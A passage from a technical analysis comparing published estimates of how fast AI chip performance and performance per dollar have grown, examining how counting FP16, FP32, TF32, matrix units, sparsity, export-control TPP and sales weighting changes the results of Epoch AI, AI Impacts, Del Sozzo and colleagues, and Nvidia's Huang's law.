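| Used for machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 [1.54–3.13] | 2.00 [1.69–2.43] |

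The main FP32 result agrees with the 2.5-year doubling time that the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 forecast. FP16 price-performance doubled slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that price-performance was probably improving at similar rates in both precisions and continued with FP32, for which it had the most data. Hobbhahn later called FP32 the wrong measure for modern machine learning, though.

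### Why the two studies disagree

AI Impacts and Epoch AI disagree about FP32 as well as FP16. AI Impacts estimated that FP32 price-performance took 17 years to grow tenfold, while Epoch AI estimated 8.2 years. The estimates differ partly because AI Impacts looked only at the cheapest chips. When Epoch AI kept only the best-value chip of each month, its estimate rose from 8.2 to 9.8 years.

Market prices explain some of the rest. In March 2011, the Radeon HD 5850 had the lowest price per FP32 FLOP/s in AI Impacts' market data, having dropped from $259 at launch to $185. Its price per FLOP/s was about a quarter below the best release price per FLOP/s at the time. If both series ended at the same price in 2020, the lower starting price alone would slow the trend from a tenfold fall in 13.5 years to a tenfold fall in about 17.

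Each choice has advantages for forecasting. A buyer looking for cheap computing power cares about the best chips and current prices, so a card that nobody would buy shouldn't affect the trend. But there are few of the best chips, and Epoch AI counted only nine data points behind AI Impacts' fast FP16 trend, which it thought too few for a reliable estimate. Market prices provide more data points, with about 60 monthly minima from 2015 to 2020, but neighbouring minima often come from the same card, so they add less information than 60 independent points would.

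AI Impacts also started its FP32 trend in 2011 but its FP16 trends in 2015, and didn't publish an FP32 trend for the later period alone. Using the same period for both wouldn't necessarily have narrowed the gap. The record low release price per unit of FP32 performance didn't fall between 2017 and early 2020, so FP32 prices may have fallen more slowly after 2015 than over the longer period.

Part of the FP16 trend may also come from a change in which makers' chips are in the data. The FP16 release prices begin in September 2014, but Nvidia didn't sell graphics cards with FP16 arithmetic until 2016, so the earliest FP16 cards in the series are presumably AMD's.

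Counting matrix units makes the largest difference, but Epoch AI's FP16 figures for 91 chips probably leave them out, in which case the figures can't show how large that difference is. In Epoch AI's data, FP16 speed doubles every 2.91 years and FP32 speed every 2.31 years. Matrix FP16 ran at 8 to 16 times the speed of vector FP32 on Nvidia's V100 and A100. If such ratios were common among the later chips in the data, FP16 speed should have grown faster than FP32 speed had matrix units been counted. Epoch AI's trend in FP16 performance per dollar, tenfold in 7.6 years (range 5.6 to 12), should therefore be compared with AI Impacts' FP16 trend without matrix units, which was tenfold in 10 years.

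### How large a difference Epoch AI could have missed

A non-significant difference between two growth rates can mean that the rates are equal or that the data are too noisy to tell them apart. Epoch AI estimated that FP16 price-performance grew by 0.131 orders of magnitude per year, with a range of 0.083 to 0.179. Over ten years, that range corresponds to gains of 7-fold to 62-fold. FP32's growth rate of 0.122 gives a 17-fold gain, so the data are consistent with equal growth. They are also consistent with AI Impacts' tenfold gain for FP16 without matrix units.

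AI Impacts' hundredfold gain with matrix units lies outside the range, but Epoch AI's summary of earlier work reports a slower rate for it. The summary lists AI Impacts' results as doubling times, and two of the three don't match the headline figures in the original study.

| Speed measured | AI Impacts' headline (years per tenfold gain) | Doubling time this implies (years) | Doubling time in Epoch AI's summary (years) |
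|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 17 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| FP16 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| FP16, with matrix units | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Epoch AI's range for FP16 starts at 1.69 years, so it includes a doubling time of 1.8 years but not 1.5. The reason for the mismatch isn't clear. The summary's FP32 figure of 4.4 years corresponds to a tenfold gain in 14.7 years, about halfway between AI Impacts' results for release prices and market prices. The summary's matrix figure corresponds to a tenfold gain in 6.1 years, slower than anything AI Impacts reported for that series, including the slow end of its 95% range.

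FP16's estimated growth rate was 0.009 orders of magnitude a year higher than FP32's. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% range for the difference is −0.040 to +0.058. At the ends of that range, FP16's advantage over FP32 would shrink to 0.4 times its starting value or grow to 3.8 times in ten years. Only a difference of at least about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, enough to triple the advantage in a decade, would have been statistically significant.

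Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated price trends for both precisions, using Nvidia's data-centre chips and including their matrix units. They found that performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year at FP16 and 31.3% at FP32. The table compares these rates with the earlier ones, in orders of magnitude per year.

| Study | FP16 growth | FP32 growth | Difference | Change in FP16's advantage over ten years |
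|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, without matrix units | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | × 2.6 |
| AI Impacts, with matrix units | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | × 26 |
| Epoch AI | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | × 1.2 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | × 2.0 |

Epoch AI's range for the difference includes every row except AI Impacts' result with matrix units, which compares FP16 on matrix units with FP32 on vector units over a period when matrix units first appeared. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as FP32, so both their FP16 and FP32 data include matrix speeds after 2020. They also fit their trends over 18 years. Both choices make the difference smaller.

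Another weakness of Epoch AI's comparison is that it fitted the FP32 trend to 470 chips and the FP16 trend to 91. If both trends covered the same chips, price would cancel out, and the gap in growth between FP16 and FP32 would be the same for speed as for price-performance. In Epoch AI's data, FP16 grew 0.009 orders of magnitude a year faster than FP32 in price-performance but 0.027 slower in speed. These figures imply that prices rose about 2% a year among the 470 chips and fell about 6% a year among the 91. The effect of using different chips, 0.036 orders of magnitude a year, is four times the difference in price-performance that Epoch AI was testing.

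Fitting both precisions to the same 91 chips would have avoided this problem. It would also have given a narrower range. Two cards with similar speeds can have very different prices, but that variation would cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed on each chip. On vector units, that ratio is usually one or two.

### Twenty cards with very slow FP16

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI removed the FP16 figures for 20 graphics chips because they thought the figures might be errors, but kept the FP32 figures for the same chips. On those 20 chips, FP16 speed was about one-sixtieth of FP32 speed, while on every other chip FP16 was at least as fast as FP32.

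The figures were very likely correct. Some chips in Nvidia's 2016 generation, including the GTX 1080 gaming card, ran FP16 at one sixty-fourth of their FP32 speed, and the 2017 edition of Nvidia's *CUDA C Programming Guide* lists the low FP16 speed. Epoch AI didn't name the 20 chips, but a factor of about 60 is hard to explain otherwise.

Ryan Smith had measured the same thing a year earlier for AnandTech's *FP16 Throughput on GP104*, a 2016 article about the chip in the GTX 1080. The card's FP16 speed was so low in his tests that he asked Nvidia about it, and Nvidia confirmed the result. Its theoretical FP16 speed was about 138 billion FLOP/s, compared with almost 9 trillion in FP32. Each processing block had 128 FP32 units and only one extra unit that could handle a pair of FP16 numbers. On the P100, all the FP32 units could handle FP16 pairs.

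AnandTech suspected that Nvidia kept FP16 slow on its gaming cards for commercial reasons. An earlier gaming card, the GTX Titan X, had the same memory capacity and the same FP16 and FP32 speed per clock cycle as Nvidia's more expensive Tesla M40, and many people bought it for computing. A gaming card with slow FP16 couldn't take sales from the P100 in the same way. If so, the price of FP16 speed in 2016 depended partly on how Nvidia separated its gaming and data-centre customers, and less on the cost of making FP16 circuits.

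The cards could still store numbers in FP16 and convert them to FP32 for the calculation, so owners didn't need to use the slow unit. A contributor to the forum thread *Half-precision throughput on compute 6.1* pointed out that this could speed up some programs, because FP16 numbers take up half the memory. Ho and Wong, in *Exploiting half precision arithmetic in Nvidia GPUs* (2017), left the GTX 1080 out of their tests because its FP16 support was slow and mainly there for compatibility. On the P100, most of their 12 test programs ran more than 1.5 times as fast with paired FP16 numbers as with FP32. Without pairing, FP16 helped little and sometimes made a program slower.

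How an analyst treats the 20 cards can have a large effect on the FP16 trend. Suppose that the other 91 cards are spread evenly over the years 2015 to 2021, follow Epoch AI's FP16 trend and run FP16 at twice their FP32 speed. Suppose also that all 20 slow cards came out at the start of 2017 with typical FP32 price-performance. A straight-line fit then gives these results:

| Treatment of the 20 cards | FP16 growth (orders of magnitude per year) | Doubling time (years) |
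|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| Use their FP32 speed as their FP16 speed | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Keep the official FP16 speed | 0.26 | 1.2 |

Keeping the official figures for this one generation of gaming cards would roughly double the growth rate, because the slow cards pull down the early part of the trend line. If these cards had come out later than the average card, keeping the figures would have reduced the growth rate instead.

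Epoch AI was therefore right not to fit a trend through these figures, even though its reason was probably mistaken. Using the FP32 speed would have been better than leaving the cards out, since owners could get that speed with FP16 data. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the FP32 speed for Nvidia chips that had no FP16 circuits. AI Impacts didn't face the problem because it fitted its trend to the lowest prices, and a card with such slow FP16 is never the cheapest source of FP16 performance.

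## Specification sheets: how counting matrix units changes the answer

Specification sheets list each chip's speed at several precisions, so analysts can check whether FP16 speed is growing faster than FP32 speed without price data. Epoch AI currently reports that the 16-bit speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years and describes the 32-bit trend as similar. Del Sozzo and colleagues report much faster growth, with doubling times of 1.43 years for FP16 and 1.67 years for FP32. Both results depend heavily on how the analysts count matrix units. On Nvidia's fastest chips, FP16's advantage over FP32 changed in a few sudden steps. A trend line fitted to that advantage can rise, stay flat or fall, depending on the starting year and on whether TF32 counts as FP32.

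### Average speedups over FP32

Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos wrote Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI hardware, which covers 47 chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments. They estimated that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 2.6 years. They divided each chip's speed in a shorter format by its FP32 speed and averaged the results, because too few of the chips had TF32 or matrix FP16 figures to estimate a trend. The third column of the table converts these averages into years of progress at the FP32 rate.

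| Format on matrix units | Average multiple of FP32 speed | Equivalent years of FP32 progress | Multiple on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 | 5.3 | 7 |
| FP16 | 8 | 6.9 | 15 |
| 8-bit integer | 13 | 8.5 | 30 |
| 4-bit integer | 18 | 9.6 | not given |

Epoch AI puts the equivalent progress at three to nine years, though even the smallest multiple in the table corresponds to more than five years. It gives the FP16 speedup as roughly 10 in its summary and 8 in the body of the study, and calls the estimate very speculative. The averages leave out chips that were no faster in the shorter format than in the longer one, so they reflect what dedicated hardware adds and overstate the gain on a typical chip.

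These multiples are averages over chips from several years, so they can't show whether the multiple rose over time. It varied widely between chips, from about 8 on the V100 to 15 on the H100. Among the study's 23 chips with matrix units, the number of units per chip showed no trend, which is consistent with Nvidia mostly making each unit more powerful. The Titan V of 2017 had the most, about 640, compared with 528 on the H100.

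The choice of format also changes which chip is the best buy. In FP32, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card offered the most operations per dollar in Epoch AI's data. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value than the AMD card. According to Epoch AI's dataset, the RTX 4090 is 1.4 times as fast as the AMD card in FP32 and 2.8 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. If it costs between 1.4 and 2.8 times as much, it is therefore worse value in FP32 but better value at 16 bits.

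Hobbhahn later wrote that FP32 was the wrong thing to look at in modern machine learning because it leaves out matrix units and shorter formats, and that he and his co-author had known this when they published the 2022 price study. The slow FP32 trend had persuaded him that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, and that most AI progress came from spending more on larger training runs. He still believes spending explains most of that progress, but now thinks effective computing power has probably grown faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

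The comment is clearly right about the level of performance, since an FP32 figure understates a modern chip's performance by a factor of eight or more. It is less clear that FP32 gives the wrong future growth rate.

### A 16-bit series with two kinds of speed in it

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) fitted a trend to a much larger set of chips for Epoch AI's current series and found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. The underlying data have a separate column for 16-bit speeds on matrix units, but the ordinary FP16 column mixes vector and matrix speeds.

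The FP16 column lists the H100 SXM at 130 trillion FLOP/s, its vector speed. But it lists the B200 at 2,200 trillion and AMD's MI300X at 1,300 trillion, the same figures as in the matrix column. Eight chips, all released in November 2021 or later, have identical entries in both columns. Another six have no entry in the matrix column but run FP16 at about 8 to 16 times their FP32 speed, which only matrix units could explain. The FP16 column also lists the H100 PCIe as faster than the H100 SXM, at 200 trillion FLOP/s, although the PCIe version is slower in FP32, TF32 and matrix FP16.

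A straight-line fit to the logarithms of all 84 entries in the FP16 column gives growth of 36% a year, exactly the published rate, so the headline trend evidently includes the matrix figures. Removing them changes it a good deal:

| Speeds in the series | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 column, all 84 entries | 36% | 2.3 |
| FP16 column without the eight duplicated entries | 27% | 2.9 |
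| FP16 column without all 14 apparent matrix speeds | 19% | 3.9 |
| 16-bit matrix column, 59 entries | 33% | 2.5 |
| FP32 column | 28% | 2.8 |

The matrix speeds affect the trend so much because nearly all of them come at the end of the series. Using the B200's matrix speed of 2,200 trillion FLOP/s instead of its vector speed of 80 trillion makes the chip pull the trend line up rather than down. Nearly half of the published 36% comes from this switch from vector to matrix speeds.

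Counting matrix units also changes how 16-bit growth compares with FP32 growth. In the mixed column, 16-bit speed grows faster than FP32 speed by 0.09 doublings a year, enough to double its advantage in about 11 years. With vector speeds only, it grows more slowly than FP32 by 0.10 doublings a year, and with matrix speeds only, it grows faster by 0.05. Starting the FP32 series in 2016, so that it covers about the same years as the matrix speeds, lowers FP32's growth to 26% a year and raises the matrix-only difference to 0.07.

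Epoch AI describes the published trends as "similar". They do differ, but the difference is weak evidence about hardware. Vector FP16 speed has grown more slowly than FP32 speed, as in Epoch AI's 2022 study, and matrix speed has grown slightly faster.

Even a clean matrix series would include different chips from the FP32 series. Epoch AI has an FP32 speed for Google's 2017 TPU v2 but not for later TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 or Microsoft's Maia 100. Google's fastest listed 16-bit speed rose from 45 trillion FLOP/s on the TPU v2 to 920 trillion on the TPU v6e in 2024, doubling every 1.6 years. An FP32 trend misses this progress because it can't include the later TPUs.

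In its introduction to the hardware database, Epoch AI says that raw operations per second rose about 20% a year, and it treats matrix units and shorter number formats as a separate source of improvement. That rate is close to the 19% that remains in the FP16 column when the matrix speeds are excluded.

### How Del Sozzo and colleagues count

Del Sozzo, Fleming, Kenneth Flamm and Neil Thompson restricted their study to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure of performance.

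Three rules determine which speeds enter the fit:

- The speed at each precision is that of the fastest unit on the chip. Matrix units therefore replace vector units in the FP16 series from 2017 and in the FP32 series from 2020.
- TF32 counts as FP32, which the authors say they do for simplicity.
- Chips from before 2016 get their FP32 speed as their FP16 speed.

The dataset does not seem to be distorted by the very slow FP16 units on some chips from 2016. One of these chips, the P40 data-centre card, would have an FP16 speed of about 0.19 trillion FLOP/s, one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed. The lowest FP16 speed in the dataset is 0.35 trillion FLOP/s, for the C870 of 2007.

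Under these rules, speed grew 62% a year in FP16 and 51% in FP32, while speed per dollar grew 41% a year in FP16 and 31% in FP32. The gap between the two precisions is 0.10 doublings a year for both measures. The FP16 and FP32 trends cover the same chips, 102 for speed and the 68 with a known price for speed per dollar. Price therefore cancelled out of the comparison between precisions, unlike in Epoch AI's price study.

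Counting sparsity raises the growth in speed to 73% a year for FP16 and 61% a year for FP32. The gap between the two formats stays at 0.10 doublings a year, because Nvidia introduced sparsity for both in the same generation, doubling both official speeds.

The authors report 90% confidence intervals and treat two growth rates as different when their intervals don't overlap. The approximate widths of the intervals can be calculated from other numbers in the paper. In a straight-line fit to *n* points, the standard error of the slope is the slope times √((1 − *R*²)/(*R*²(*n* − 2))), where *R*² is the share of the variation that the line explains. *R*² is 0.91 for FP16 and 0.88 for FP32, which gives intervals of about 58% to 66% a year for FP16 and 48% to 55% a year for FP32, and these don't overlap.

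The paper also reports growth rates for 18 chips that its authors picked as the best of their year. FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year and FP32 speed about 58%. The same calculation gives ranges of roughly 63% to 74% for FP16 and 52% to 64% for FP32, which overlap slightly.

These ranges assume that the chips are independent observations, but many aren't. The 102 chips come from only 12 generations and include near-copies such as the A100 and the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for export to China with slower connections between chips. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 102, and the ranges should be wider. A bigger problem is that the confidence intervals don't account for the choice of counting rules, which matters more than the noise.

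### The gap comes from three steps

The table lists the advantage of FP16 over FP32 under these rules for each generation. The last column shows what the advantage would be if FP32 always meant vector FP32.

| Years | Nvidia's main data-centre chips | FP16 speed ÷ FP32 speed, counting TF32 as FP32 | FP16 speed ÷ vector FP32 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | C870 to M60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | P100 | 2 | 2 |
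| 2017–2019 | V100 | 8 | 8 |
| 2020–2023 | A100, H100 | 2 | 15–16 |
| 2024–2025 | B200, B300 | 2 | 31–36 |

The ratio of FP16 to FP32 performance rose from 1 to 2 when Nvidia added paired FP16 arithmetic, then to 8 when it added matrix units for FP16. It fell back to 2 when Nvidia let the matrix units take 32-bit inputs through TF32, and it has stayed there. Over the full 18 years, FP16 performance doubled relative to FP32, and it had already done so by 2016.

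If we take one chip a year from 2007 to 2025, with the ratios in the third column, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of those ratios, the line rises by 0.10 doublings a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same gap between the FP16 and FP32 growth rates of 102 real chips. These three steps can therefore account for the whole gap without any steady divergence.

The same exercise for other periods gives very different gaps:

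| Years in the fit | Growth of FP16's advantage, counting TF32 as FP32 (doublings per year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | +0.26 |
| 2007–2025 | +0.10 |
| 2017–2025 | −0.30 |
| 2020–2025 | 0 |

An analyst whose data started in 2017 would conclude that FP32 speed was growing much faster than FP16 speed, because TF32 gave FP32 its own jump three years later. If FP32 means only vector FP32, the fitted ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed for 2007–2025 grows by 0.33 doublings a year instead of 0.10. FP16 speed would still double every 1.43 years, but FP32 speed would double only every 2.7 years, fairly close to Epoch AI's estimates. Counting TF32 as a 32-bit format removes about two thirds of the gap between the two growth rates.

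Treating TF32 as FP32 is hard to defend numerically, given TF32's low precision. It makes more sense as a description of use, because a developer with an FP32 program gets most of the benefit of the matrix units just by switching TF32 on. Epoch AI isn't fully consistent about this. The notes to its database list "FP32/TF32" as one format, but its performance data have a separate column for TF32.

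The growth rates also depend on the starting point. Each figure in the next table comes from only two chips, an early one and the B300 (August 2025). The B300 runs at 80 trillion FLOP/s in vector FP32, about 1,250 trillion in TF32 and 2,500 trillion in matrix FP16.

| First chip | FP16 doubling time (years) | FP32 doubling time, counting TF32 (years) | Vector FP32 doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
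| C870 (2007) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| P100 (2016) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| V100 (2017) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Estimates from two chips are crude, but the pattern is plain. The FP16 doubling time is short only when the first chip predates matrix units. From the V100 onwards, when all the FP16 speeds come from matrix units, the doubling time is nearly two years. A ten-year forecast would give a gain of about 127-fold with a doubling time of 1.43 years, but only about 38-fold with one of 1.9 years.

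Some of the recent growth also came from using more silicon. Nvidia built the B200 and B300 from two large dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits), while the A100 and H100 have one. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the two dies as one chip, as a buyer would. Per die, matrix FP16 speed quadrupled from the A100 to the B300, doubling every 2.6 years. The extra die speeds up FP16 and FP32 equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them.

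### One series or two

Del Sozzo and colleagues found FP16 growth 26 percentage points above Epoch AI's 36% and FP32 growth 23 points above its 28%. They give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI covers about 170 devices from many makers, so rarely used chips get as much weight as the ones most developers train on. It also keeps vector and matrix speeds in separate series, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider the wrong way to measure progress.

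They argue for a single series because vector and matrix units compete for space on a chip. The B300 has very few FP64 vector units and very fast matrix units, so an analyst who tracked only one kind would misread what Nvidia was doing. A user also can't add the two speeds together. For a matrix multiplication, it makes sense to use the fastest unit available, and a single series tracks that unit's speed from one generation to the next.

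Separate series for vector and matrix units have advantages too. A matrix unit can't replace a vector unit in the parts of a program that don't multiply matrices, so the combined series describes only one kind of work. More importantly, a separate series shows when a jump is over, whereas the move to matrix units in 2017 still steepens the slope of the combined series. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes number formats, and their objection also applies, less severely, to a series that mixes two kinds of unit.

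As with spliced FP32 and FP16 figures, the combined series is useful for showing what developers could do in the past, but the matrix series alone is better for forecasting, even though it is short.

By a rough estimate, extending the series back before matrix units accounts for slightly more than half of the disagreement with Epoch AI, and the choice of chips accounts for the rest. Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend is 0.70 doublings a year. The rate is about 0.53 for Nvidia's flagship chips since the V100, using only matrix speeds, and 0.41 for Epoch AI's matrix column, which covers nearly the same years but many makers.

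The mix of makers also affects how a jump looks in the data. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that AMD added matrix units in 2020 and Intel in 2022, three and five years after Nvidia. In a dataset of all three, this one-off change is spread over five years and looks more like steady growth.

The criticism about rarely used chips also applies partly to the MIT study. It includes each chip model once in its fit, so the L2, a small card from 2023, counts as much as the H100. Restricting the data to one maker's data-centre line removes gaming cards and obscure accelerators, but weighting the remaining chips by use would require sales figures.

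Del Sozzo and colleagues make a similar complaint about a study of generative AI's effect on productivity by the economists Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a FLOP/s fell about 24% a year. Baily and colleagues took their data from TechPowerUp, an online database of graphics cards that mostly lists vector speeds. They combined laptop, desktop and data-centre chips and used only FP32. In their data, speed grew 23% a year and prices fell 1%, while in the MIT study FP32 speed grew 51% and prices rose 15%.

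The MIT authors call these results largely different from their own, which is true of speed and price taken separately. But a 24% yearly fall in the price of a FLOP/s is equivalent to a 32% rise in FLOP/s per dollar, and the MIT study found a 31% rise for FP32. (The separate rates for speed and price imply a rise of only about 24%, so the 24% fall may be a loosely stated figure.) Nvidia's data-centre chips became both faster and more expensive, so much of the difference disappears when speed is divided by price.

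The two sources also treat prices differently, though this can't affect the gap between precisions. Del Sozzo and colleagues use release prices without adjusting for inflation. For its own comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete Nvidia server by the eight chips inside and adjusts for inflation with a price index for the data industry. Adjusting for 2.5% inflation, for example, would raise the MIT growth rate for FP16 speed per dollar from 41% to about 44%.

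### From the P100 to the B200

Comparing two Nvidia chips shows how much the counting rules can change the measured trend. Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016 and the B200 in March 2024. The speeds below are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| What counts as the chip's speed | P100 | B200 | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, vector units only | 19 | 80 | 4.2-fold | 3.9 |
| FP32, vector units only | 9.3 | 62 | 6.7-fold | 2.9 |
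| FP16, fastest unit | 19 | 2,250 | 118-fold | 1.2 |
| FP32, fastest unit, counting TF32 | 9.3 | 1,125 | 121-fold | 1.2 |
| Shortest format available, with sparsity | 19 | 20,000 | 1,053-fold | 0.8 |

Precision makes little difference here once the kind of unit is fixed. On vector units, FP16 performance grew somewhat more slowly than FP32, and on the fastest unit the two grew at the same rate. Measuring matrix units instead of vector units cuts the FP32 doubling time from 2.9 years to 1.2. Using the faster version of the B200 found in Nvidia's GB200 systems would shorten the vector FP32 doubling time to 2.4 years.

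The last row is Huang's law. According to the version Nvidia presented in 2024, AI computing power rose a thousandfold in eight years. For each generation, Nvidia uses the peak speed in the shortest format the chip supports, starting with FP16 on the P100 and ending with FP4 with sparsity on the B200. An earlier, slower version, which Epoch AI discussed in its 2022 price study, was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling time of 1.08 years.

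The thousandfold gain can be broken down by source. Nvidia's figure of 20,000 trillion is for FP4 with sparsity. Moving from FP16 to FP4 multiplies the speed by four and sparsity doubles it again, so the equivalent dense FP16 speed is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI lists the same speed for the B200 chips in the GB200, alongside the 90 trillion in vector FP32.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
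|---|---|---|
| Faster vector FP32, from 9.3 to 90 trillion FLOP/s | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Higher FP16 speed relative to vector FP32, from 2 to 28 times | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Shorter numbers, from FP16 to FP4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Counting sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,053 | 10.0 |

Only about a third of the doublings would appear in an FP32 series. Matrix units account for the largest share and could provide more doublings if Nvidia continued to give them a growing part of the chip, as it did between the H100 and the B300. The last three doublings are much harder to repeat, because number formats can't get much shorter and a second doubling from sparsity would require matrices in which at least three of every four values are zero.

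Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Huang's law amounts to growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest rate in their own study. They also object that the law is based on only five chips.

### What each study counted

The table gives doubling times for speed, not price-performance. The FP32 times range from 1.67 to 3.3 years, and those for 16 bits or fewer range from 0.8 to 2.9 years. The fastest trends in both columns include a change from vector to matrix units.

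| Source | Chips | 16-bit speeds counted | 32-bit speeds counted | 16-bit doubling time (years) | 32-bit doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics chips, 91 with FP16 | Probably vector | Vector | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 47 AI chips | Matrix, as an average multiple of FP32 | Vector | No trend fitted | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, current series | About 170 AI chips, 84 in the FP16 column | Vector for most chips, matrix for at least 14 | Vector, with TF32 separate | 2.3 | 2.8 |
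| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre chips | FP32 speed before 2016, then the fastest unit | Vector, then TF32 from 2020 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Baily and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD chips of all classes | None | Vector | No trend fitted | 3.3 |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | 5 Nvidia chips | Shortest format on the fastest unit, down to sparse FP4 | None | 0.8 | No trend fitted |

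## Sales data and measured speed

Between 2023 and 2025, each dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak performance every year. Counting one chip at its 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed, which developers had hardly begun to use for training, lowers the rate to about 40%. Measurements on working systems show that shorter formats speed up training much less than specification sheets suggest, but that the capacity to run finished models has recently grown faster than peak speed.

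### Counting dollars instead of models

A trend based on a list of chip models gives each model the same weight, however many the maker sold, and changes when new models launch. Weighting by sales counts each dollar spent equally, so the trend changes when buyers switch to a new chip. At the end of 2025, for example, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 but accounted for under 3% of spending, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much and accounted for 53%.

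In 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to 24 chips. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%, so it doubled every 1.7 years. That is somewhat faster than the 41% Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 speed per dollar.

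Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 60% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% at the end of that year. Three years of data with one such change are little to base a forecast on, and extrapolating 49% a year assumes another gain as large as Blackwell's about every two years.

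Sales figures also reflect things other than chip design. Nvidia made the H20, a slowed-down version of the H100, to comply with US limits on exports to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for 10% of spending in late 2024. Without it, average performance per dollar in that quarter would have been 9% higher. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin.

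The sales numbers are estimates too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, which gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025. Jensen Huang gave a figure equivalent to 3 million. If Huang's number and the revenue are both right, Blackwell chips cost 15% less than Epoch AI assumes and their performance per dollar is 18% higher.

### Total Processing Performance

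Epoch AI's series measures each chip by its Total Processing Performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The measure comes from US export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rules, exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some chips below that figure also need one. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The H20's TPP is 2,368.

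Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits cancels out the gain from shorter numbers if halving the bits doubles the speed. This works within the H100's matrix units, but not when comparing its matrix units with its vector units, and it fails for the newest chips at 4 bits. The table uses dense speeds. The GB300 is the version of the B300 in Nvidia's largest systems, where it runs about 10% faster.

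| Chip | TPP in FP32 (vector) | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | not supported |
| B300 | 2,500 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000–56,000 |
| GB300 | 2,600 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The export rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP. For the B300 that is FP4, which gives the chip about 3.5 times the TPP of an H100, compared with 2.3 times at 8 bits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objects to such comparisons in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) because many AI programs can't use FP4 in place of FP8. It estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips are counted in FP8, and 49 times as much if they are counted in FP4. An earlier IFP estimate based on TPP was 31 times.

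Epoch AI's sales series evidently uses the GB300's FP4 performance. It lists the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which has a TPP of about 300, so the GB300's TPP in the series must be about 60,000. The last column below shows the series recalculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data using the GB300's 8-bit TPP of 40,000.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | With the GB300 counted at 8 bits |
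|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2024, first | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2024, fourth | 20% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2025, second | 60% | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 2025, third | 72% | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| 2025, fourth | 79% | 2.32 | 1.91 |

The fitted growth rate drops from 49% to 40% a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.7 to 2.0 years. Over ten years, the lower rate would produce a 29-fold gain instead of a 54-fold one. At 8 bits, the GB300 is worse value than the GB200 it replaced because it costs more and is no faster. Buyers paid the higher price for more memory and FP4 performance.

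An FP32 series would have looked different again. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys 1.55 times as much 16-bit matrix speed as a dollar spent on an H100 in 2025, but about a quarter less FP32 vector speed. So whether speed per dollar rose or fell from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell (the GB300's) depends on the format.

### H100-equivalents

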